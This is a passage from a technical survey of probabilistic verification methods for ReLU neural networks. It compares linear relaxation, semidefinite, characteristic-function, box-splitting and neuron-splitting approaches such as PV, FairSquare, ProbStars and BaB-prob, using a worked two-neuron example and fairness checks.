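The lower bound also needs a small correction because the chords lie above the ReLUs only for x between −3 and 3, and a Gaussian input can fall outside that range. A strict bound can count only the inputs between −3 and −9/7, which gives 0.098. Weng and colleagues scale Gaussian noise so that 99.7% of it lies in D, and they write their Gaussian formula with an "approximately equal" sign. The 0.3% outside D hardly matters at η = 0.90, but it rules out a proof at η = 0.9999 because the strict lower bound can never exceed 0.997. Bounded noise avoids this limit because all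 of it can lie in D.

### Why loose linear functions give loose probabilities

The lower function is not positive anywhere between −9/7 and 4/3, where f is positive, and x falls in this interval with probability 0.81. The chords are exact at x = −3 and x = 3, where a normal variable almost never falls. The gap between f and the lower function is 3.5 at x = 0 and is largest, at 3.67, at x = 1. Chords that are exact at the ends suit a worst-case proof, which often depends on the corners of the region, but a probability depends mostly on the middle.

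A smaller region tightens the chords but leaves out more probability. On [−2, 2] the lower function is −x, and the bound rises to P(−2 < X < 0) = 0.477. The asymmetric interval [−3, 1.3] from the worst-case proof gives a bound of 0.902, but finding it requires knowing roughly where f changes sign.

The upper bound depends on the slopes chosen for the lines below the ReLUs:

| Slope for x | Slope for 2x − 2 | Upper function | Upper bound on the probability |
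|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 8/3 − (7/6)x | 0.989 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 − 3x | 0.909 |

The slopes in the middle row make each lower line parallel to its chord, as in Fast-Lin, one of the bound propagation methods that PROVEN builds on. With both slopes equal to 1, the upper function coincides with f where f crosses zero, so the bound is exact and refutes the statement at η = 0.95. No choice of slopes improves the lower bound, because the chords have no free parameter.

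The experiments of Weng and colleagues show the same dependence. On the two-layer MNIST network, the gain over the worst-case radius was 23% with parallel lines and 76% with slopes adapted to each neuron. Lowering the required probability further barely increased the radius. On a three-layer network, the certified radius grew by only 2%, from 0.0352 at 99.99% to 0.0360 at 5%, even though by Hoeffding's inequality the 5% guarantee needs a margin m only a thirteenth as large, relative to the noise, as the 99.99% guarantee does. At that radius the lower function is already close to zero on the clean image, so the certificate is limited by the relaxation rather than the noise.

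### Ellipsoids and semidefinite programming

A worst-case proof on a region guarantees at least the probability of that region. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, apply this to an ellipsoid centred on the mean. For a Gaussian X with n components, the ellipsoid

(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ r

contains X with probability p if r is the p-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. For other distributions, r = n/(1 − p) is always large enough, by Chebyshev's inequality. The guarantee then holds for every distribution with the given mean and covariance, but it is weaker.

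To check the ellipsoid, they describe each ReLU by quadratic constraints. The equation y = max(0, z) is equivalent to

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y² = zy.

The last condition makes y equal to 0 or z, and the other two select the larger. Further inequalities link pairs of neurons. Membership in the ellipsoid is a quadratic inequality too, say q(x) ≥ 0. Let r(x, y) be a weighted sum of the ReLU constraints that is never negative when y is the vector of ReLU outputs for x, and let s(y) be an expression that is at most 0 only for safe outputs. The method looks for a number τ ≥ 0 and weights in r such that

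τq(x) + r(x, y) + s(y) ≤ 0 for all x and y.

Inside the ellipsoid the first two terms are non-negative, so s(y) cannot be positive and the output is safe. A quadratic expression is never positive if its matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Searching for suitable weights under this condition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. This is a relaxation because the inequality must hold for all x and y, including pairs that the network never produces.

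The ellipsoid makes the bound looser even if this check is exact. In the two-neuron example, the ellipsoid is an interval centered at 0 that must end below 4/3. It therefore leaves out all the safe inputs below −4/3, and the method can guarantee a probability of at most 0.818. If only the mean and variance of X are known, this limit falls to 0.4375. A failed check does not show whether the probability is below η, so the method cannot refute a statement.

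The method is also limited by network size. Fazlyab and colleagues tested it on networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of 10 to 50 neurons, and they computed ellipsoids for the output rather than deciding whether a threshold was met. The method ran out of memory or time in Wang and Tsiotras's main experiments.

### Propagating the distribution itself

Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, try to compute the output distribution instead of bounding it. The characteristic function of a random vector Z is φ_Z(t) = E[exp(i t·Z)], where i is the imaginary unit and E the expected value. It determines the distribution completely, and a linear layer changes it in a simple way:

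φ_(WZ+b)(t) = exp(i t·b) φ_Z(Wᵀt).

For the ReLU of a single number z, they use the identity

2exp(it·max(0, z)) = 1 + exp(itz) + exp(itz)sgn(z) − sgn(z),

where sgn(z) is 1 for positive z and −1 for negative z. After taking expected values, they compute the terms with sgn by a Hilbert transform, an integral that they evaluate numerically on a grid. An inversion formula at the end turns the characteristic function of the output into a probability.

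These steps are exact for a single neuron, apart from numerical error. The next linear layer adds the outputs of several neurons, which requires their joint distribution. Pilipovsky and colleagues instead multiply the neurons' separate characteristic functions, which is correct only if the neurons are independent. Neurons in the same layer usually share inputs, which makes them dependent.

In the two-neuron example, both ReLUs depend on the same x and are large together. Treating them as independent underestimates how often this happens and gives 0.939 instead of 0.909. A verifier using this number would accept the false statement at η = 0.92. Because the result can be too high or too low, it is an estimate rather than a bound.

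The method can handle distributions that the other methods cannot. Pilipovsky and colleagues ran it on 1,000 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, using Cauchy inputs, which have no mean or variance. At the finer settings, the computed probability differed from an estimate based on 10,000 random samples per network by 0.021 to 0.026 on average, and the computation took about 18 seconds. They attribute the errors to the numerical transform. The independence assumption may also contribute, since reducing the step size from 0.5 to 0.1 did not reduce the error. In a network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons, the computed distributions of the individual neurons they plotted stayed close to the sampled ones, so the assumption does not always cause as much error as it did in the small example.

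### Multipliers that are functions

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, return to guaranteed bounds and generalise Lagrange multipliers, the numbers that optimisation theory attaches to constraints. Their multipliers are functions, one for each layer. The idea is already visible with a single multiplier λ on the input. Let c(x) be 1 if f(x) ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise, so that the probability of a violation is E[c(X)]. For any function λ,

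E[c(X)] ≤ E[λ(X)] + max over x in D of (c(x) − λ(x)).

This holds because c equals λ plus the difference c − λ, which never exceeds its maximum. The first term uses the distribution, and the second is a worst-case problem. If λ = c, the second term is 0 and the bound is exact, but computing the first term is then the original problem. Berrada and colleagues prove that with multipliers on every layer, any choice of multipliers still gives a valid bound and the best choice gives the exact value. Finding the best choice is intractable in general, so they use gradient descent to search within simpler families of functions.

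In the two-neuron example, with X cut off at −3 and 3, the restriction loosens the bound considerably. With a linear multiplier λ(x) = θx, the first term is 0 because X has mean 0. The best slope, θ = 3/13, bounds the violation probability by 0.692, so P(f(X) > 0) is at least 0.308. With an exponential multiplier, the bound also depends on the spread of X. Setting λ(x) = exp((4/3)x − 16/9) gives a violation probability of at most exp(−8/9) = 0.411, which raises the lower bound to 0.589. Both lower bounds are far below 0.909, even though both calculations solve the worst-case part exactly.

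Berrada and colleagues found a similar difference on a convolutional network with 9,972 neurons. The task was to recognise images unlike the training data under any noise distribution from a family with bounded support and limited spread. The guaranteed lower limit on the detector's AUC, which is 100% for perfect separation, was 5.4% using only the bounds on the noise, 5.6% with linear multipliers, and 23.2% with multipliers that add an exponential to a linear function. The method requires inputs with bounded support, and its results depend heavily on the preliminary bounds for each layer.

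### What later methods kept

When η lies between the bounds from a single relaxation, more computing time helps only if better slopes or multipliers exist. To narrow the gap, *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates preactivation ranges from samples. These ranges are narrower than the proved ones, so they give tighter linear functions. The method certifies radii up to 3.31 times as large as those of earlier probabilistic methods, but its guarantees hold only with a confidence of 99% or more.

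Other work keeps the bounds certain and refines the relaxation. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) encloses a general network between two ReLU networks and derives bounds on the general network's whole output distribution. These bounds converge to the true distribution as the resolution increases. Wang and Tsiotras's BaB-prob starts with PROVEN's calculation, then divides the problem and repeats the calculation on each part.

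## Provable probability bounds by dividing the input space

Bound propagation gives tighter linear functions on smaller regions. A verifier can therefore improve its probability bounds by cutting the input space into boxes and bounding f on each box separately. A box is safe if the lower bound on f is positive there, since every input in it then meets the specification. It is unsafe if the upper bound is negative, and undecided otherwise. The boxes overlap at most on their faces, so for continuous inputs their probabilities add up:

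L = total probability of the safe boxes
U = 1 − total probability of the unsafe boxes

The true probability lies between L and U, and the gap U − L is the probability of the undecided boxes. Splitting an undecided box may decide part of it and can never widen the gap.

Boxes have the advantage that their probabilities are easy to compute. If the inputs are independent and F_i is the cumulative distribution function of input i, the box with limits l_i and u_i has probability

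(F_1(u_1) − F_1(l_1)) · … · (F_n(u_n) − F_n(l_n)).

Several boxes together can prove a claim that no single box can. In the earlier example, f(x) = 2 − x1 − x2 with independent standard normal inputs, the best single safe box had probability 0.708. Vertical cuts at x1 = −0.6, 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.8 divide the plane into strips. Each strip up to 2.8 contains a safe box that extends upwards until its upper right corner touches the line x1 + x2 = 2. These ten boxes have a total probability of 0.9006, which is enough for η = 0.90.

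### FairSquare: boxes from a logic solver

*FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) used this idea to check decision-making programs for discrimination. The tool of the same name accepts decision trees, linear classifiers and small ReLU networks. It translates the program into a logical formula over the real numbers that is true for exactly the inputs of interest, such as the applicants whom the program hires.

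FairSquare then searches for boxes inside that region with Z3, an SMT solver. An SMT solver searches for variable values that make a formula true, and the formula may contain arithmetic. Here the variables are the limits of a box, and the formula requires every point of the box to lie in the region. Quantifier elimination first converts this requirement into inequalities on the limits. For the region x ≥ y ≥ 0, the inequalities are l_y ≥ 0 and l_x ≥ u_y, where l and u are the lower and upper limits, because x ≥ y holds throughout the box if it holds at the corner with the smallest x and the largest y. One solution is the box with x from 5 to 7 and y from 0 to 5.

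After each solution, FairSquare adds the box's probability to the lower bound. To prevent double counting, it also constrains the next box to lie entirely to one side of this one in at least one dimension. The same search on the negated formula finds boxes outside the region, which gives the upper bound.

Without further constraints, the solver might keep returning boxes far out in the tails, where there is hardly any probability. FairSquare therefore approximates each input's density by a step function, whose integral the solver can express in linear arithmetic, and requires every side of the box to have at least a minimum probability under this approximation. This threshold starts at 1, and FairSquare lowers it whenever no remaining box meets it. A poor approximation slows the search but cannot make the bounds wrong, because FairSquare computes each box's contribution from the actual distribution.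 FairSquare also extends each box as far as the formula allows, one dimension at a time.

The solver has to work with the exact formula for the whole program, which takes a lot of computation. The ReLU networks in the experiments had two or three inputs and one or two hidden neurons.

### PV: boxes from branch and bound

Boetius and colleagues replace the logic solver with linear bound propagation. Their algorithm, PV (for "ProbabilisticVerification"), starts with a single box that covers the whole input space, and with the bounds L = 0 and U = 1. It then repeats five steps:

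1. PV selects the N undecided boxes with the highest probability, since settling them would improve the bounds most. A graphics processor can handle all N at once.
2. It runs CROWN, a standard form of linear bound propagation, to find a lower and an upper bound on f over each selected box.
3. It removes the boxes where the lower bound is at least 0, which are safe, and those where the upper bound is below 0, which are unsafe. (PV tests f ≥ 0 instead of f > 0.)
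4. It adds the probability of the new safe boxes to L, subtracts that of the new unsafe boxes from U, and checks whether the bounds now settle the question.
5. It cuts each remaining selected box in two along one dimension and returns the halves to the list.

PV cuts a bounded continuous range at its midpoint. It cuts a range that is unbounded in both directions at 0, and a range from a to infinity at 2a or 1, whichever is larger. Repeated cuts of the unbounded part therefore fall at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The mirror-image rule applies to ranges that extend to minus infinity. The part that remains unbounded soon has so little probability that PV stops selecting it, so there is no need to truncate a Gaussian beforehand.

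For whole numbers, PV rounds the new limits so that no value falls between the halves. For example, ages from 18 to 65 have the midpoint 41.5 and split into 18 to 41 and 42 to 65. A categorical input such as occupation usually enters the network as a list of indicators, with 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. Splitting on one indicator separates the inputs in that category from the rest.

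PV must also choose which dimension to cut. The simplest rule cuts the longest side of the box. BaBSB, the rule that worked best in the experiments, adapts Bunel and colleagues' rule for worst-case verification. It tries a cut in every dimension, bounds f on the resulting halves with fast but rough interval arithmetic, and keeps the cut that brings one half closest to a verdict. A third rule uses BaBSB for most cuts but cuts the longest side at every k-th level of splitting.

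The method needs a formula for the probability of a box. Independent inputs have one, and so do mixtures of such distributions and Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution from a chain of conditional ones. A Gaussian with correlated components does not, but PV can move the correlation into the network. If the covariance matrix is Σ = AAᵀ and X has independent standard normal components, then Z = AX + μ has mean μ and covariance Σ. The map from X to Z is a linear layer, so PV places it in front of the network and cuts the space of X. For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the layer is

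z1 = x1 + μ1 and z2 = 0.8x1 + 0.6x2 + μ2.

A box in the space of X corresponds to a parallelogram in the original input space. This change of variables is exact, but it adds one more layer to the network to propagate bounds through.

PV can also restrict the inputs to a region with slanted sides. It encloses the region in a box, then divides the probability that an input is in the region and meets the specification by the probability that it is in the region.

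### Seven cuts in the two-neuron example

For the two-neuron example, where f(x) = 2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 2), a single relaxation gave a lower bound of only 0.099. With N = 2, PV processes both halves of each cut in the next round, and its rules produce the following sequence:

| Cut at | Box that this settles | Values of f there | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x below 0 | 2 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.841 | 1 |
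| 2 | x above 2 | below −2 | 0.841 | 0.977 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 | −2 to −0.5 | 0.841 | 0.933 |
| 1.25 | 1 to 1.25 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.894 | 0.933 |
| 1.375 | 1.375 to 1.5 | −0.5 to −0.125 | 0.894 | 0.915 |
| 1.3125 | 1.25 to 1.3125 | 0.0625 to 0.25 | 0.905 | 0.915 |

After the cuts at 0, 1 and 2, the bounds are L = 0.841 and U = 0.977, which do not settle the statement at η = 0.90 or at η = 0.95. The cut at 1.5 lowers U to 0.933, which refutes the statement at η = 0.95. The threshold 0.90 is closer to the true probability of 0.909, and proving the statement there takes three more cuts, at 1.25, 1.375 and 1.3125, which raise L to 0.905. The interval from 1.3125 to 1.375, which has probability 0.010, is still undecided, but the proof does not need it.

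The example is unusually favourable because the ReLUs bend at x = 0 and x = 1, where the rules place the first two cuts. After these cuts, no neuron is unstable in any box, so the bounds on f are exact and PV only has to locate the point 4/3 where f changes sign. If the ReLUs bent elsewhere, the bounds would be too loose on some boxes where f is positive throughout, and those boxes would need further cuts.

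### Several probabilities at once: demographic parity

Some requirements compare probabilities instead of setting a threshold for one. Demographic parity asks whether a classifier approves people from a disadvantaged group nearly as often as people from an advantaged group:

P(yes | disadvantaged) / P(yes | advantaged) ≥ γ,

where γ = 0.8 is a common choice. Writing out the conditional probabilities gives four ordinary ones:

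p1 = P(yes and disadvantaged), p2 = P(disadvantaged),
p3 = P(yes and advantaged), p4 = P(advantaged).

The requirement becomes p1·p4/(p2·p3) − γ ≥ 0.

Each of the four is the probability that a single number is non-negative, so PV can bound it with boxes. Let y1 and y2 be the network's scores for yes and no, and let x_a be an input that is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for everyone else. Then p1 is the probability that min(y1 − y2, −x_a) is non-negative, which happens exactly when the network answers yes and the person is disadvantaged. For p3, the expression is min(y1 − y2, x_a − 1). Including age − 18 as another argument of each minimum restricts the comparison to qualified people, in this example those aged 18 or over.

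PV runs one box search for each probability, in parallel, and combines the four pairs of bounds by interval arithmetic. Suppose the groups are equally large, p1 lies between 0.18 and 0.22, and p3 lies between 0.24 and 0.28. The ratio p1/p3 then lies between 0.18/0.28 ≈ 0.64 and 0.22/0.24 ≈ 0.92, which is too wide a range to decide whether parity holds for γ = 0.8. If further cuts narrow p1 to between 0.205 and 0.21 and p3 to between 0.245 and 0.25, the ratio is at least 0.205/0.25 = 0.82, so PV proves parity without computing any of the probabilities exactly.

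An example from Albarghouthi and colleagues shows why the check needs a model of the applicants as well as the program. Applicants have a college rank with mean 25 and standard deviation 10, where lower is better, and years of experience with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. About 16% belong to a protected group, whose college ranks are 5 places worse. The program hires anyone from a top-five college and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank exceeds −5. It never reads the applicant's ethnicity, yet it hires about 9.0% of the protected group and 18.6% of the others. The ratio of these rates is 0.48, so FairSquare refutes the requirement that it exceed 0.9. If the program multiplies experience by five before subtracting the rank, the ratio rises to about 0.95, and FairSquare proves the requirement.

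### Why the bounds are valid, and when they reach a verdict

PV's soundness follows from the validity of CROWN's bounds, which guarantee that f is non-negative on every box that PV counts as safe and negative on every box that it counts as unsafe. The safe boxes therefore form a subset of the inputs with f ≥ 0, so L ≤ P(f(X) ≥ 0). Similarly, the unsafe boxes have a total probability of at most P(f(X) < 0), so U ≥ P(f(X) ≥ 0). Both inequalities hold after every round, so a user can stop PV at any time and keep valid bounds. When a specification involves several probabilities, interval arithmetic combines their bounds into valid bounds. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors in the computed probabilities.

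Completeness also requires the bounds to converge, and the proof imposes three conditions:

- The bounds on f must close in on its actual values as a box shrinks to a point. CROWN satisfies this condition.
- The splitting rule must eventually cut every dimension that still has some width.
- The selection rule must eventually pick every undecided box with positive probability. Taking the most probable boxes first is enough, because repeated cutting either settles the boxes ahead in the queue or makes them less probable than the one that is waiting.

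PV keeps splitting the box around any input with f > 0 until the box is small enough that the lower bound on f over the box is positive. PV then counts the box as safe. Every input with f > 0 therefore ends up in a safe box, so L converges to the true probability p. The same argument applies to U, so it also converges to p.

If p differs from η, both bounds eventually fall on the same side of η as p, and PV stops with the right verdict. If p equals η, PV may never stop, even though the bounds converge. In the two-neuron example with η = Φ(4/3), every cut between 1 and 2 is at a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, never at 4/3, so L stays below η and U stays above it. FairSquare's completeness result also excludes the case where p equals η.

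The proof also excludes networks that are constantly 0 on a region of positive probability, because the lower bound on f may approach 0 there without reaching it. For such a network, the user can require f ≥ ε for a small positive ε instead.

The theorem does not cover BaBSB, which might neglect one dimension forever. It covers the rule that regularly splits the longest side, and this rule performed about as well as BaBSB in the experiments.

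### Choosing the cuts from samples

Cutting at the midpoint ignores where f changes sign. In April 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a method that estimates this boundary from samples and uses the estimate to place the cuts. Like PV, it always works on the most probable undecided box.

Within that box, the method draws random inputs, partly from the input distribution and partly from a uniform one, and runs the network on them. Samples from the input distribution concentrate in the probable parts of the box, while the uniform samples cover its margins. If some outputs are safe and others unsafe, the boundary passes through the box, and the method draws again, favouring inputs near the boundary. Because the boundary's location in the input space is unknown, the method uses the distance between the network's output and the limit of the specification instead. The further an output is from that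 limit compared with the others, the more likely the method is to discard the sample.

The remaining samples train a regression tree, a model that predicts a number through a series of questions such as "is x3 below 0.7?" Training chooses each question to minimize how much the values vary within each side, with an adjustment for the samples' spread in the dimension being split. Each question splits a single dimension, so the leaves of the tree, where the questions end, are boxes. CROWN then classifies each leaf as safe, unsafe or undecided.

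Suppose the method has reached the interval from 1 to 2 in the two-neuron example, and the samples cluster around 4/3. A tree could then cut at 1.30 and 1.36. Since f is 0.1 at the first point and −0.08 at the second, these two cuts give the bounds 0.903 and 0.913, which prove the statement at η = 0.90. Bisection needed four cuts of the same interval. The network's outputs on the samples affect only where the tree cuts. An unlucky sample wastes time but cannot invalidate the bounds, because CROWN still has to prove f positive or negative on the whole leaf.

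Li and colleagues also argue that their method always narrows the gap below any chosen ε, by adapting the usual proof for branch and bound. Their argument is less complete than the one for PV because they do not show that the trees eventually cut every dimension. In the experiments they stop earlier, once no undecided box has a probability above ε. Many small undecided boxes can remain, so the final gap may be much larger than ε.

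### Why the number of boxes grows with the number of inputs

Boxes that cross the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs stay undecided, however a method chooses its cuts. With one input, the boundary consists of isolated points, and each bisection halves the interval around such a point. In the two-neuron example, the gap after k bisections of the interval from 1 to 2 is roughly 0.16/2^k, so it falls below 0.001 after about eight bisections.

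With two inputs, the boundary is a curve, and the undecided boxes lie along it. Let X be uniform on the unit square and f(x) = 1 − x1 − x2, so the boundary is a diagonal. Cutting the square into four equal squares settles two of them, except at the corner where they touch the diagonal. The diagonal crosses the other two, which remain undecided. Each further round of cutting doubles the number of undecided squares and halves their total probability. The gap first falls below 1% after seven rounds, when 128 squares are still undecided.

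The same procedure on a cube, with the boundary x1 + x2 + x3 = 3/2, takes eight rounds and leaves 98,304 undecided boxes. With five inputs and the boundary at a sum of 5/2, eight rounds leave about ten billion. With n inputs, the boundary has n − 1 dimensions, so halving the side of the boxes halves the gap but multiplies the number of boxes that cross the boundary by about 2^(n−1). Better-shaped boxes reduce these numbers, but no finite set of axis-parallel boxes can exactly fill a region with a slanted side, as Albarghouthi and colleagues illustrate with a triangle.

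Because CROWN's bounds can be loose, a box with many inputs may need cuts in most of its dimensions before CROWN can prove that the specification holds or fails throughout it, even if the boundary is some distance away. Cutting the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image once would produce 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236.

The growth is less severe if the network ignores some inputs, because a good splitting rule doesn't split those dimensions. It also depends on the threshold, since a verifier can stop with a wide gap when p is far from η. Discrete inputs have finitely many combinations, but that number also grows quickly. Boetius and colleagues built a series of fairness problems from US census data in which one input allows 2 combinations, four allow 38,000, and eight allow 2.4 billion. A box can cover many combinations, but PV still exceeded its one-hour limit with eight inputs.

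Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their method suffers from this growth in the worst case. They observed that some boxes barely touch the boundary but need many cuts before the rest is settled, and they suggest shrinking such boxes or replacing them with more flexible shapes.

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) shows how much the direction of a cut can matter in worst-case verification. Its example is the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x), which computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Any box around the corner (1, 1) contains points on both sides of the line y = x, so the second neuron is unstable there, and bounding its ReLU by the chord puts the output's upper bound above 1. Axis-parallel cuts shrink this box but never complete the proof. One slanted cut along y = x fixes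 the sign of the neuron's preactivation on each side, which makes the network linear there. On the ACAS Xu networks, slanted cuts reduced the number of splits by up to two orders of magnitude compared with an established tool that uses axis-parallel cuts.

A probabilistic verifier could leave the corner box undecided, because the box's probability shrinks towards 0. Slanted cuts could still help in other regions where unstable neurons loosen the bounds. But the pieces would no longer be boxes, so multiplying one-dimensional probabilities would no longer give their probability. Boetius and colleagues consider cuts on hidden neurons promising for probabilistic verification, but say the main difficulty is the amount of computation needed to integrate over such pieces.

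## Provable probability bounds by splitting on hidden neurons

A verifier can also divide the inputs by the sign of a hidden neuron's preactivation, as worst-case verifiers do for large networks. This removes the cause of loose linear bounds, but the pieces have slanted faces, which makes their probabilities harder to compute. BaB-prob, published in September 2025, uses this method, and Wang and Tsiotras describe it as the first probabilistic verifier to combine branch and bound with neuron splitting.

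### What a fixed sign gains and what it costs

Linear bound propagation loses precision only at unstable neurons. Splitting on the sign of a neuron's preactivation z makes its ReLU linear in each part (z in one, 0 in the other), so neither part needs a chord for that neuron. Splitting the input space into boxes helps less, because the neuron may stay unstable in many of them.

In the first hidden layer, a preactivation has the form w·x + b, so fixing its sign restricts the inputs to one side of a flat boundary. Fixing several signs restricts them to a polytope, a region with flat faces. A deeper preactivation is linear in x once the signs of all the neurons it depends on are fixed, and fixing its own sign then adds another flat boundary. If some of those signs are not fixed, the region can have a more complicated shape. For example, the preactivation ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1 equals |x| − 1,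 which is non-negative on two separate pieces, x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1.

Multiplying one-dimensional probabilities works for boxes but fails for regions with slanted faces. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal inputs, and take the region where x1 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ 0. Each condition holds with probability 0.5, but they hold together with probability 0.375 instead of the product, 0.25, because both depend on x1. Here the exact value follows from symmetry, since the region is a wedge covering 135 of the 360 degrees around the mean. Most polytopes have no such formula, so a verifier has to integrate numerically.

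For Gaussian inputs, the difficulty of the integral depends on the number of faces as well as the number of inputs. A polytope with four faces is defined by bounds on four linear expressions in X, which are jointly normal, so its probability is an integral over at most four dimensions, even if X is an image with 784 pixels. Each further split can add a dimension.

### SpaceScanner: patterns found by running the network

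Two older methods also divide the inputs by the signs of hidden neurons, but they follow each complete sign pattern separately. Converse, Filieri and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, introduced SpaceScanner, a tool that finds these patterns by running the network on concrete inputs. For each input, it collects the constraints that describe the network's response, then computes bounds on the probability that a random input satisfies them. It rejects any input that would produce a response it has already recorded. Boetius and colleagues classify this technique as concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") and describe the resulting regions as disjoint polytopes.

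In the two-neuron example, f(x) = 2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 2) with a standard normal input, such a search might start with the inputs −0.7 and 0.4, which reveal the regions x < 0 and 0 ≤ x < 1. The specification holds throughout both regions, and their combined probability is 0.841. The search has not yet covered the remaining inputs, so the bounds on P(f(X) > 0) are 0.841 and 1. An input of −1.5 would repeat a known pattern. An input of 1.2 would reveal the last region, x ≥ 1, where f(x) = 4 − 3x, and the search could then complete the calculation.

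The search can stop at any time and still give valid bounds, which tighten as it explores more patterns. Converse and colleagues contrast these bounds with statistical estimates, which can underestimate the effect of improbable inputs. But each pattern may cover very little probability. If a network had 100 unstable neurons whose signs behaved like independent coin tosses, a billion patterns would have a combined probability below 10⁻²¹.

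### ProbStars: sets that carry their probability through the layers

Hoang-Dung Tran's group introduced another method in 2023, which moves a whole set of inputs forward through the network. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines a ProbStar by a centre c, a matrix V, a list of linear conditions Cα ≤ d, and a normal distribution for the vector α. It represents the points

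c + Vα with Cα ≤ d,

and its probability is P(Cα ≤ d).

A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns c into Wc + b and V into WV. The probability and the conditions on α stay the same. At a ReLU, the method checks whether the corresponding coordinate can have both signs. If so, it makes two copies of the ProbStar. One copy adds the condition that the coordinate be non-negative and keeps its value, while the other adds the condition that it be negative and sets it to 0. After the last layer, the method adds the condition for a violation to every remaining ProbStar and sums the probabilities. The sum is correct because no input can follow two different sign patterns.

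In the two-neuron example, the starting set limits α to between −3 and 3. The method ends with three ProbStars, on which f equals 2, 2 − α and 4 − 3α. Only the last contains violations, from α = 4/3 to α = 3, and their probability is 0.0899. The values of α outside the starting set have a total probability of 0.0027, so a guarantee for the untruncated input must allow a violation probability of up to 0.0926.

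Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, describe a tool that offers this exact search and a cheaper version. The cheaper version discards intermediate sets whose probability is below a chosen limit. Since a discarded set may contain violations, the upper bound has to allow for its probability. They compared the two on an ACAS Xu network:

| Search | Output sets | Time | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
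| Exact | 376,352 | 21 minutes | 0.000009 |
| Discarding sets below 0.00001 | 4,874 | 4 minutes | between 0.000004 and 0.054 |

Each discarded set is negligible by itself, but together they make the upper bound about 6,000 times the exact value.

The exact value is itself doubtful. Tran and colleagues also tested the network on ten million random inputs and found four violations, which gives an estimate of 0.0000004. A violation probability of 0.000009 would produce about ninety, and chance cannot explain the difference. One possible cause is numerical error, since the exact value is a sum over 80,621 unsafe sets and the tool has to compute each set's tiny probability numerically.

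### BaB-prob: bounding incomplete sign patterns

BaB-prob fixes only some of the signs and uses linear bounds for the other neurons. It stores its work as a list of branches. A branch consists of a set C of sign constraints, such as "the third neuron's preactivation is negative", together with two numbers p_L and p_U that satisfy

p_L ≤ P(f(X) > 0 and C holds) ≤ p_U.

To find these numbers, BaB-prob runs linear bound propagation over the region D that contains the inputs. It treats the neurons in C as linear and relaxes the other unstable ones. This gives linear functions f_L and f_U with f_L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ f_U(x) for every x in D that satisfies C. It also gives linear functions z_L and z_U that bound each preactivation z from below and above.

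For the lower bound, BaB-prob counts an input only if the linear functions prove that it belongs to the branch and meets the specification. For the upper bound, it counts every input for which they do not rule this out. Written as inequalities with 0 on the right, the conditions are:

| Condition | Inequality for p_L | Inequality for p_U |
|---|---|---|
| f > 0 | −f_L(x) ≤ 0 | −f_U(x) ≤ 0 |
| z ≥ 0 | −z_L(x) ≤ 0 | −z_U(x) ≤ 0 |
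| z < 0 | z_U(x) ≤ 0 | z_L(x) ≤ 0 |

Stacking the inequalities in each column, with one row for f and one for every sign constraint, gives a linear system. With a matrix P and a vector q for the lower bound, and P′ and q′ for the upper bound,

p_L = P(PX + q ≤ 0) and p_U = P(P′X + q′ ≤ 0),

where the P outside the brackets denotes probability. If X is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, then PX + q is normal with mean Pμ + q and covariance PΣPᵀ. Each bound is then the probability that no component of a normal vector is positive. For other distributions, BaB-prob can integrate the density or use sampling. Wang and Tsiotras used sampling in their experiments even for Gaussian inputs, so the guarantees below apply to the algorithm with exact probabilities.

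The printed formula replaces f > 0 with f ≥ 0, so it gives the wrong probability for networks such as f(x) = ReLU(x), which are 0 on a whole region. Keeping the strict inequality, as the proof does, avoids the error.

The search starts with one unconstrained branch, which has the bounds that PROVEN computes. At the start of each round, BaB-prob adds up the lower bounds of all branches to get L and the upper bounds to get U. If L ≥ η it returns TRUE, and if U < η it returns FALSE. Otherwise it picks the branch with the largest gap p_U − p_L, chooses an unstable neuron, and splits the branch into one with the added constraint z ≥ 0 and one with z < 0. It then recomputes the linear functions and the probability bounds for both.

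A branch whose gap is 0 needs no further splitting, but it stays in the list because its probability still counts towards L and U. To save memory, BaB-prob chooses the neuron for a branch's next split as soon as it creates the branch. It can then discard the linear functions and keep only the constraints, the two bounds and the chosen neuron.

### Two splits in the two-neuron example

On D = [−3, 3], the initial branch has the bounds 0.099 and 1. Suppose BaB-prob first splits on the preactivation x.

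In the branch x < 0, the first ReLU is 0. The second neuron's preactivation still ranges from −8 to 4 over D, so its ReLU lies between 0 and the chord 2(x + 3)/3. This gives

f_L(x) = −(2/3)x and f_U(x) = 2.

Both functions are positive for every negative x, so both bounds equal P(X < 0) = 0.500.

In the branch x ≥ 0, the first ReLU is x, and the same chord gives

f_L(x) = −(5/3)x and f_U(x) = 2 − x.

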